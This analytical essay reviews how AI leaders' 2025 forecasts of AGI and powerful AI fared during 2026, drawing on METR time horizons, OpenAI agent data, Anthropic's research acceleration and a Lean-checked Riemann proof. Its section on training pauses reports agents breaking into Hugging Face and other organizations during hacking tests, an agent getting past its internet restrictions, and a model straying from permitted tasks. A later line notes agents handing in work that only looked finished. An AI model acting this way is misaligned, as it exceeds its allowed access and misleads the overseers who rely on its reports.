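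Greenblatt guessed that he would have given what happened with AI-written code a little over twice Amodei's probability. Combining that with a miss on powerful AI moves the 65 to 35 odds to about 80 to 20. But he guessed this after he knew the result, so it deserves less weight than a forecast he published in advance.

Missed checkpoints do not add up in the same way. Suppose Anthropic's view gave the June 2026 checkpoint a 50% chance and Greenblatt gave it 10%. If the two views started at even odds, a miss would shift the odds to about 64 to 36 in Greenblatt's favor, almost as far as missing the final date would. Missing the final date as well would add little evidence, because anyone who expected smooth progress would already have stopped expecting powerful AI by early 2027.

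## 2026: what lab leaders said next, and whether their dates held

Greenblatt had advised Anthropic to move its date later if AI progress in 2026 was too slow for an early-2027 arrival. Amodei published two long essays in the first half of the year, and in both he said roughly how long was left without naming a year. Hassabis moved his date earlier, Altman set himself a deadline of 31 December 2026, and in November Musk announced that superintelligence was already here.

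### Amodei's year or two

In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", though it could also be considerably further out. He presented this as a restatement of *Machines of Loving Grace*, but that 2024 essay had given 2026 as the earliest plausible date, which was then roughly one to two years away. Repeating the 1–2 year estimate fifteen months later without naming the year moved his earliest plausible date to January 2027.

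One repetition is weak evidence that his date keeps slipping, and January 2027 still fits "late 2026 or early 2027". He also hedged more than he had in 2025. He saw a "strong chance" that powerful AI would come very soon, but acknowledged that he might be wrong and that AI could advance far more slowly than he imagined.

By June 2026, Amodei was more confident that powerful AI would arrive, but his date for it was later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that powerful AI is "likely" if the scaling laws hold for "only a year or two longer", which means between June 2027 and June 2028. The earlier date falls just before the start of July 2027, when Greenblatt planned to judge Anthropic's forecast. Read literally, the essay makes Anthropic's date the best case.

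How far his date slipped depends on which 2025 forecast you start from. The table compares the midpoint of the June 2026 window, December 2027, with the midpoints of three earlier windows.

| Forecast from 2025 | Middle of its window | Change by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's blog post, March | About January 2027 | 11 months later |
| Amodei at Davos, January | July 2027 | 5 months later |
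| Amodei at the Council on Foreign Relations, March | March 2028, midway between March 2027 and March 2029 | 3 months earlier |

All three forecasts slipped by less than the time that had passed since he made them, which was 15 months for the blog post and 17 for Davos. The blog post's date slipped the most. The Council forecast, the only one with a percentage, hardly moved. If his 75% is split equally between his answers of two, three and four years, it gives a 50% chance by March 2028 and 75% by March 2029, or about 56% by June 2028. "Likely" by June 2028, reduced a little for the chance that the scaling laws fail, gives about the same figure.

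So Amodei's own estimate probably stayed fairly steady, and the blog post had overstated it from the start. This is a partial defence of his judgement, but less of one for Anthropic, which published the date that now looks least accurate.

On 12 September he asked the industry to slow down. He thought "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it for alignment research, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). He did not say that "critical levels" meant powerful AI. If he meant something close to it, a slowdown of one or two years would move his June window to somewhere between June 2028 and June 2030. That would still just fit Anthropic's February 2025 statement that the country of geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030.

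### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's first research deadline was to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026. On 30 August the Japanese site Ledge.ai reported in a headline that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, already had an intern's abilities (*OpenAIアルトマンCEO、年末までに「AGIと呼べる」内部システムを持つ見通し* (2026)). A week later OpenAI announced that it had met the goal.

The intern needed supervision. The company's own data show that people had to step in on more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

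That is consistent with OpenAI's definition, in which the intern works under human direction. But the definition also covers tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and these tasks were shorter. The figure also leaves out failed tasks. If agents had succeeded at 70% of all tasks, for example, they would have finished fewer than 35% without help.

OpenAI published this definition only when it claimed success, so outsiders could not have used it to judge the goal beforehand. The original aim was to speed up OpenAI's researchers, and an agent that needs help on most of its half-day tasks could still do that if helping takes minutes and the task would have taken hours. Outsiders can say at most that OpenAI met a modest goal on time by its own measure.

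The second goal, an automated researcher by March 2028, requires a much bigger step. In September 2026, the company had 18 months left to get from agents that need help with a day's work to agents that run whole projects.

### Altman's AGI by the end of the year

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had "definitively answered" how far text models can go: "it is going to go to AGI" (Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). He gave no date, but he expected much better models that year.

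In August, Altman told TIME's Alex Heath that before the end of 2026 OpenAI would have a system he would consider AGI, according to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026). Heath interviewed OpenAI's leaders at length for *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026), which set out their plans for the company. The Ledge.ai headline specifies an internal system, so OpenAI would not have to release it for the forecast to come true.

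Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, estimated that the company had covered about 80% of the distance to AGI. Infobae points out that no scale exists for measuring that distance. Even an accurate 80% would not show how long the rest would take, because the last part might be the hardest.

Altman's deadline is much earlier than the one he implied in January 2025, when he forecast that AGI would probably arrive before January 2029. It is also hard to reconcile with his half-joking proposal in December 2025 that everyone agree "we built AGIs" and move on. Eight months later, he was again describing AGI as something OpenAI had yet to build.

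His test for AGI had changed too. In August 2025 he had said that GPT-5 fell short partly because it could not keep learning after release. A year later he put the most weight on invention, saying that the ability to invent new things in a way that matters was especially close to what he understood by AGI. He expected Astra to be OpenAI's first model with that ability. In a demonstration for TIME, 16 Astra agents divided up a research-level mathematics problem, worked on the parts separately and combined their work into a possible proof.

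OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September and said that it had saturated ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve in full. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, got two scores for Astra that day, using different harnesses (the software that feeds a model its information and manages its memory). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI.

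The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and Gary Marcus also disputed that it was. They had good reason, whichever score is fairer. A perfect score would show that a system can solve new puzzles that ordinary people can solve, whereas OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous and able to do most paid work. The help that OpenAI's agents needed that same month is better evidence about autonomy than any puzzle score.

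Altman has a stronger case on invention. In June 2025 he predicted that systems able to find novel insights would likely arrive in 2026. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page paper, written with Astra's help, on a new mathematical approach to quantum gravity. Another physicist, Nathaniel Craig, used Astra on a problem in particle physics that had gone unsolved for more than 50 years, according to Inc. Russia. Other physicists are still debating the first result, and Craig says the second needs more research before anyone can use it. If these results hold up, Altman was right, though both physicists worked alongside the model.

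Altman spoke in public again on 1 December, at a conference run by Amazon's cloud business. In *The rate of change has really been astonishing*, Moore (2026) reported that he spoke of a "new renaissance". Altman said that progress had accelerated in 2026 and would accelerate again in 2027, and that by the end of that year what people expect AI to do would have "totally changed". According to Business Standard (2026), he also said that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe.

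The word AGI does not appear in Business Standard's account, although his deadline was 30 days away. A machine smarter than anything else known would presumably count as AGI, so he may have been describing the system he had promised in August. But he may also have been promoting a product, because OpenAI and Amazon announced a wider partnership at the same event.

Of these forecasts, Altman's is the easiest for its author to fulfill, because the system can stay inside the company and he decides whether it qualifies. Declaring AGI would also have far smaller consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft than it would have before April 2026, when OpenAI's payments to Microsoft stopped depending on AGI. If Altman declares it before the new year, his declaration will show that the system meets his own standard, but it will be little evidence that the system meets the charter's definition unless OpenAI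 lets outsiders test it.

### Hassabis from ten years to three

Of the lab leaders who still had a date for AGI, Hassabis changed his the most. Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, a profile that first appeared in the Wall Street Journal's magazine in October, reported that earlier in 2026 he had expected AGI in three to five years and that he now expected it in two to three. "It's soon," he said. "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

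Several outlets reported Hassabis's earlier statements. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) starts with his remark to Axios in December 2025 that AGI could still be five to ten years away. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 traces his statements from April onwards in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). The table lists the statements in order, with the dates they imply.

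| When | What Hassabis said | Dates implied | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | December 2030 to December 2035 | Tom's Guide |
| January 2026 | Still a 50% chance by the end of the decade | Median of about 2030 | A Letter a Day |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By April 2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly sooner | About 2030 | Tom's Guide |
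| June 2026 | Three to five years, with an error of at most one | June 2029 to June 2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 | Mint |

Between December and October, the early end of his window moved 26 months earlier and the late end moved more than six years earlier. But in January he put the median at about 2030, the earliest plausible date in his December range. The two statements were only weeks apart, so the range probably overstated how far away he thought AGI was. His October forecast is only a year or two earlier than the January median.

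He hardly changed his estimate for most of the spring. "Within five years", "around 2030" and "three to five years" all mean about the same time. He made his main revision between June and October.

Outlets disagree about both his original estimate and his later one. Kanchwala notes in *'It's Soon'* that reports conflict on the figures he gave at Davos and at a summit in India. The Tom's Guide headline says "by 2028", while its text says 2028 or 2029. A summary line on the Chinese article says that AGI may appear within two years. The headline and the summary line give only the early end of his range.

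The two outlets also give different reasons for Hassabis's October revision. 澎湃新闻 attributes it partly to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he runs, which raised $2.1 billion in May. Tom's Guide attributes it partly to progress in agents, which he had described in May as a practice run for AGI. Neither quotes him giving its reason. Progress in agents is the more plausible explanation, because a large investment reflects what investors think of AI drug design and is weak evidence about general intelligence.

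Hassabis kept his strict definition of AGI as a system that can do everything the human mind can, Mint reported. He also made his demand for invention more exact, saying an AI should be able to reach Einstein's 1905 discoveries using only what people knew by 1901, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). In principle, a lab could run this test by training a model only on old texts, though there may be too little writing from before 1901 to train a strong one.

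In April he had listed what was still missing, including learning from new experience, better memory and more dependable reasoning. He kept his definition of AGI and moved his date, so his revision, unlike Altman's, is a claim about the speed of progress. He also moved further toward the early dates than any other lab leader. Amodei's window opened about three years before his at the start of 2025, but only about 16 months before his by October 2026.

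Two things weaken Hassabis's October forecast as evidence. In May he told Axios that he had chosen some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously, according to Tom's Guide. And since August, Koray Kavukcuoglu has run Google DeepMind day to day, while Hassabis is now Alphabet's chief scientist and the lab's chair, The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind* reports. Hassabis now has less reason to promote any one product, but perhaps also a less detailed view of the lab's daily work.

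Google DeepMind as a whole took up the same message. In September it said AGI was close and opened the DeepMind Institute to study what should follow it, according to Constantin (2026), *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

### November: Legg's 65% and Musk's superintelligence

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers and one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished a series of independent technical checks by 27 November, and the proof passed the main ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a solution, has not yet recognized the proof.

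Soon afterwards Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg had raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. The article does not quote him or say where he gave the figure, so it deserves some caution until a first-hand source confirms it. It also refers only to "AGI", while the 50% was for minimal AGI, the level of a typical person. The Russian phrase for "by 2028" can mean before the year begins, which would leave only 13 months for his forecast to come true.

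If the report is right, the change is bigger than 15 points. Legg gave 50% at the end of 2025, when three years remained until the end of 2028. Suppose minimal AGI had been equally likely to arrive in each month that it had not arrived already. After a year without it, the chance of seeing it in the remaining two should have fallen to

1 − 0.5^(2/3) ≈ 37%

Going from 37% to 65% more than triples the odds, from about 0.6:1 to about 1.9:1. The assumption is generous, because forecasters who expect steady progress put more of the chance in the later years, so a quiet first year lowers their total less. Even a forecaster who stayed at 50% would have become more optimistic.

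The Riemann proof is weak support for such a change. Legg's definition of minimal AGI requires a system with no gaps in ordinary mental abilities. Proving a famous conjecture is far from ordinary, so it shows that the best performance has improved but not that those gaps have closed.

On 22 November, Musk replied to a joke about the Riemann hypothesis by writing on X that superintelligence had arrived and welcoming readers to the singularity, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). He did not name the system he meant or offer evidence in the post, but he had called the proof a feat of superintelligence the day before, so he apparently meant Claude, a competitor's model.

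In January he had said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026 and would be by the end of 2027. If he meant the same thing by superintelligence, he was claiming that his forecast had come true a month early. But one proof, produced with a human mathematician, cannot show that a machine is smarter than everyone at everything.

Yann LeCun answered Musk within hours. He wrote that he had just learned that superintelligence existed, "but we still don't have level 5 self-driving", meaning cars that can drive themselves anywhere. Most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. This is a good objection to Musk's claim, which was about intelligence in general. It applies less well to Amodei's powerful AI, which can control robots but has no body of its own, and to Legg's minimal AGI, which covers only cognitive tasks.

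### Pauses, and how to judge a missed date

The leaders' 2025 forecasts assumed that companies would build AI as fast as they could, but from August 2026 that was no longer entirely true.

In July, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organizations during tests, paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

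OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got past its internet restrictions. The company paused training, testing and other use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, a condition with no date. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably keep to its permitted tasks in internal tests.

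Altman publicly agreed with Amodei's call to pace development. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he said safety, not business pressure, had to determine how fast OpenAI moved.

If no system is close to powerful AI by July 2027, Anthropic could fairly put some of the blame on the pauses, but pauses of a few weeks explain only a small delay. Greenblatt estimated that METR's horizon doubled about every three and a half months during 2025. At that rate, a complete six-week stop would lose about 0.4 of a doubling, leaving the horizon about a quarter shorter than it would have been. Greenblatt had expected AI to manage tasks of about 13 hours by March 2027, but for Anthropic's date to hold, it would have to do nearly everything a remote worker can by then, a gap far larger than a quarter.

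Anthropic's forecast was also about the technology, whichever company built it, so a pause at one lab delays the first powerful AI only if that lab would have built it first or if its competitors pause too. It would be reasonable to extend Greenblatt's deadline by the length of the leading companies' pauses, which on the known figures moves it from July 2027 to late summer. OpenAI's September pause could add more, depending on how long it lasted.

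A coordinated slowdown of a year or two, as Amodei proposed, would make his forecasts neither right nor wrong, because he always made them on the unstated assumption that nobody would deliberately slow down. When he listed the most likely obstacles to progress in March 2025, he did not mention companies, including his own, choosing to go slower.

A person who can help bring about a slowdown has an incentive to do so if their forecast is about to fail, because the slowdown would excuse the miss. There is no sign that Amodei proposed one for that reason, and it would be a large sacrifice to make for a forecast. But if a slowdown does come, Anthropic should say at the start how close it thinks powerful AI is. Otherwise it could claim any date it liked afterwards.

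Greenblatt's intermediate checkpoints mostly avoid this problem. The ones for March and June 2026 came before any of the pauses, so the pauses cannot explain a shortfall there. A company that missed both by a wide margin could hardly argue that a few weeks in August made the difference.

The pauses also make the evidence harder to see, because a company worried about safety has more reason to keep its best models private. Outsiders then have to take its word for what it has built. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, partly addressed this by committing Anthropic to host outside evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. In June Amodei had also proposed having an independent tester check the largest models in four areas. One of these, automated AI research, is the first of the three abilities that Greenblatt read into Anthropic's forecast, so such a test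 would bear directly on the early-2027 date.

### Where each date stood in December 2026

The second column gives each leader's position in 2025, except for Musk, whose forecast for 2025 was made in 2024. Zuckerberg is missing because he gave no date in 2025.

| Leader and event | 2025 date | Latest date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027, in Anthropic's blog post | June 2027 to June 2028, if scaling continues | Open until July 2027; his own latest window opens at about that time |
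| Altman, AGI | Probably before January 2029 | An internal system by 31 December 2026 | Moved earlier; still open, with Altman as the judge |
| OpenAI, research intern | September 2026 | Announced on 6 September 2026 | Met by OpenAI's own measure, with frequent human help |
| OpenAI, automated researcher | March 2028 | March 2028, with people and AI working in tandem | Date kept, goal softened |
| Hassabis, AGI | 2030 to 2035 | October 2028 to October 2029 | Moved earlier, same definition |
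| Legg, minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 | 65% by 2028, reported second-hand | Date kept, probability raised |
| Musk, AI smarter than any person | Probably in 2025 | Says that superintelligence has arrived | 2025 date missed; new claim unsupported |

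## 2026: measured progress and forecasters' shorter timelines

By December 2026, three months remained on the path Greenblatt had drawn to powerful AI in March 2027. Models had improved much faster than he expected on METR's tasks, but OpenAI's records of its agents doing real research showed far weaker results. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI. The AI Futures Project responded by forecasting a fully automated AI researcher in 2027.

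### METR's time horizons

METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of "at least" 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours. Greenblatt, extending METR's trend, had expected horizons that long at the end of 2026. The model reached them by May, seven months or more ahead of the trend.

METR could say only "at least" because it had too few tasks hard enough for this model. Estimating a 50% horizon requires tasks that the model fails about as often as it completes. METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

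Greenblatt's rule is to halve the figure for work inside an AI company, which turns 16 hours into one working day. The path required one working day in March 2026, the month METR evaluated an early version of Mythos Preview, so by this measure the path's first checkpoint of the year was met.

The June checkpoint was two working weeks, which corresponds to a METR horizon of about 160 hours, ten times as long as in March. No model came close, and by September the path required a horizon of many months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives METR's new estimates, which use much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that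 the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months or so.

Astra came out in September. If its horizon is 40 hours and the same rate continues, the best models of March 2027 should reach

40 × 2^(6 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 127 hours

That is about three working weeks on METR's tasks, or a week and a half inside a company. Greenblatt had expected about 13 hours inside a company by then, so his forecast would have been too low by a factor of five. Meeting Anthropic's date would still require a far bigger jump, to a system that can do nearly all remote work.

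METR's new tasks also showed where the trend may not apply. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, attributes the difference to how companies train models. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

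### OpenAI's agents at work

In November, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart and the AI 2027 scenario both greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. Benchmarks favour tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier. He based his argument on new data from OpenAI and Google about their own use of AI, and thought the gap between the charts and reality was growing.

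OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives data on the company's own researchers. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

These four numbers are enough for a rough estimate of OpenAI's internal time horizon. The estimate assumes that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time a task doubles in length, which is close to how METR fits its own curve. On that assumption, the task length at which agents succeed half the time was about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon, the length at which they succeed 80% of the time, was about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. The estimate rests on only two data points, but it agrees with Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon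 grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

The table compares the length of task that AI usually completes inside an AI company, by each of these measures.

| Measure | March 2026 | September or October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Path to powerful AI in March 2027 | One day | Many months |
| What Greenblatt expected | About 3 hours | 6 to 7 hours |
| METR's horizon, halved | At least 8 hours | About 20 hours |
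| OpenAI's research tasks | About 50 minutes | A little over 2 hours |

By METR's measure, AI did considerably better in 2026 than Greenblatt expected, but by OpenAI's it did considerably worse. OpenAI's numbers may be too low, because an agent that a researcher helped might have succeeded alone, and because research tasks include planning and judgement as well as engineering. But Greenblatt was trying to forecast ordinary work inside a company, and OpenAI's numbers measure that directly. On the path he described, by June 2026 AI usually succeeds at writing efficient, production-ready software for running a large model on a new chip. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 25% of tasks that involved writing such software.

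AI agents were much better at monitoring training runs, succeeding 79% of the time. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that they struggled to plan experiments and often handed in work that looked finished but needed a lot of correction.

### METR's visit to Anthropic

Anthropic's index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" was 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. To lead a piece of work, Claude has to do most of it while people supervise. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the index has the same weakness as a survey of staff, with the added problem that the models were rating themselves.

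The index does not measure whether research was going faster. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, it estimated a speed-up just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of its indicators. The public wording was literally true, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

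METR had already criticized Anthropic's evidence in the spring, when it reviewed the company's February risk report (METR, 2026). It concluded that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging their own speed. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before it could do all of the research.

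Anthropic then let METR study its data, including scores for unreleased models, and interview about 15 employees. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. So Anthropic had made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year.

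METR's overall estimate was "about twice as fast", though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times. It was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute faster than before, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant and that it rarely made important contributions on its own.

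There are good reasons to treat the result carefully:

- The estimate depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different analyses and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.
- The index covers tasks that are easy to check, the kind on which AI improves fastest, and growth may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists both among METR's own caveats.
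- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining what drove the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said many of its conclusions matched his own.

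The acceleration is also visible only to people who can see unreleased models. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that someone looking only at public models could argue for one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. This is the best example so far of the private information insiders had claimed to have. Outsiders could only guess at that information in 2025, but in 2026 an independent group saw some of it and found that it supported faster progress.

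### Faster engineers and faster progress

In October, Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Even if the staff were right, their estimate could be consistent with Anthropic improving its models only twice as fast.

Greenblatt had estimated that engineers working ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, because research also needs ideas and computing power. A training run may take weeks no matter how quickly engineers write the software, so faster engineers spend much of their time waiting or running experiments that are less useful than their first few.

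His estimate implies a simple rule. If progress grows as a fixed power of engineers' speed, the power is about 0.23, because 10^0.23 ≈ 1.7. The rule then gives:

| Engineers' speed | Speed of AI progress |
|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 1.13 times |
| 3 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 times | 1.8 times |
| 20 times | 2 times |

The AI Futures Project estimated that AI accounted for a 1.7-times acceleration at Anthropic, which is roughly METR's 1.9 after removing the 20% of the acceleration that had other causes. By Greenblatt's estimates, an acceleration that large requires engineers to work ten times as fast, and in November 2025 he had given only a 15% chance that AI would make them that fast by the end of 2026.

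If METR is right, Anthropic was close to the path on this measure, since the path had engineers working five times as fast in September and engineering fully automated in December. Alternatively, AI may have begun to help with the ideas as well as the code, in which case progress could speed up this much without a tenfold gain in engineering. But the conclusion depends heavily on METR's estimate. If the total acceleration was 1.4 times, and AI again caused 80% of it, the rule implies that engineers were only a little over three times as fast, which is much closer to the twofold speed-up that Kokotajlo estimated for coding in August.

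### Amodei's six properties

Amodei defined powerful AI by six properties, and AI systems met some of them much better than others by late 2026.

Running many copies at once and having them cooperate were the least difficult. In October a tenth of OpenAI's researchers were each using at least $23,000 worth of agents a day at list prices, and 16 copies of Astra had divided up a mathematics problem in the demonstration for TIME. That is far fewer than millions of copies, but the number that can run depends mostly on chips. The tests described here do not cover robots or laboratory equipment, which powerful AI should be able to operate through a computer.

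Amodei also wanted a system that can use everything a remote worker uses, with more skill than the most capable people. No system does this yet. In November a group including Hugging Face and the University of California, Berkeley, published ShellBench, a test made from more than ten million real interactions with AI agents. Agents must do everyday jobs using simulated emails, calendars, receipts and chats, which include outdated information and phishing messages. The best agents failed more than a third of their attempts. Astra, the top scorer, completed fewer than half of the tasks in all three identical attempts, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*. In one task the agents overlooked the need to pick up a child from school 79.5% of the time.

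As Greenblatt noted in a footnote for Redwood Research, his requirement that AI can work alone for hours, days or weeks might refer to how long the task would take a person or to how long the AI itself keeps working. The second reading is harder to meet, because an AI that works for weeks at many times human speed could finish something much larger. Even on the first reading, the evidence is mixed. Astra can do a week's work about half the time when a computer can check the result, but OpenAI's agents finished only 35% of half-day research tasks without help.

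The property that gets the most attention is being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. One of Amodei's examples was proving unsolved theorems, and since November 2026 it has been hard to dispute that AI can do this.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood cases, every point where the zeta function equals zero lies on a single line. The function is closely tied to how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis when asked, though it improved on a related result.

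On 20 November Levent Alpöge released the proof that he and Claude had found, as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Nobody can read that much code, so mathematicians checked it with software. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), four things had to be true:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It comes from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had vetted it.
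2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people had done this and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not an easier one. Two independent tools compared them and found them identical.
4. Each step follows from the one before. Several checking programs, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof.

The communities certified the proof the next day. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and no other unproven assumptions. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

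Lean can check Claude's work without circularity because its checker is a small program that applies fixed rules of logic, while Claude produces text by statistical prediction. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a false proof could pass all the independent versions of the checker only if they shared the same bug. So the proof is almost certainly correct.

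The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet recognized the proof and cannot award its prize before late 2028. Its rules require publication in an eligible outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the delay is no sign of doubt about the result. Alpöge admits that he does not yet follow all of the arguments, and specialists are trying to turn the code into something people can read.

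Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof for about six weeks. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he chose which approaches to pursue, while Claude developed the arguments and took on a growing share of the work. "This time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," Alpöge wrote in his note, which Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes. A professional mathematician therefore steered the search, at least early on, and powerful AI should not need that guidance.

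OpenAI had already announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the problem, on 6 October, and human experts have since worked through it, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, had not expected to see even the weaker result in his lifetime. He called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking" in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

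People still seem able to compete with AI. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford said that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without help from AI. Mathematicians are still checking the draft, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

The proof is harder to interpret as evidence of general ability. *Understanding AI* suggests that the intelligence it required may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, and that models might solve the hardest problems there while struggling to plan a wedding. ShellBench suggests the same, since Astra, which comes from the company that proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, fails at ordinary errands. Computers can also check answers more reliably in mathematics than in any other subject, which makes it the best suited to reinforcement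 learning. Amodei's definition requires such ability in most fields, including biology and writing, which have nothing like Lean to check answers.

### Forecasters move earlier

The AI Futures Project had begun to shorten its timelines well before the proof. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought METR's time horizon was doubling about every four months, rather than the five and a half they had assumed before, and newly tested models had kept to the faster trend.

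Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. This removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate. So roughly a third of his revision came from his impression of one model, and the rest came from data that other people can check.

In August the dates moved only slightly, but the group stopped relying mainly on time horizons. In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* it gave most weight to coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20, and that the amount above 1 doubled every five months. It therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

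log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

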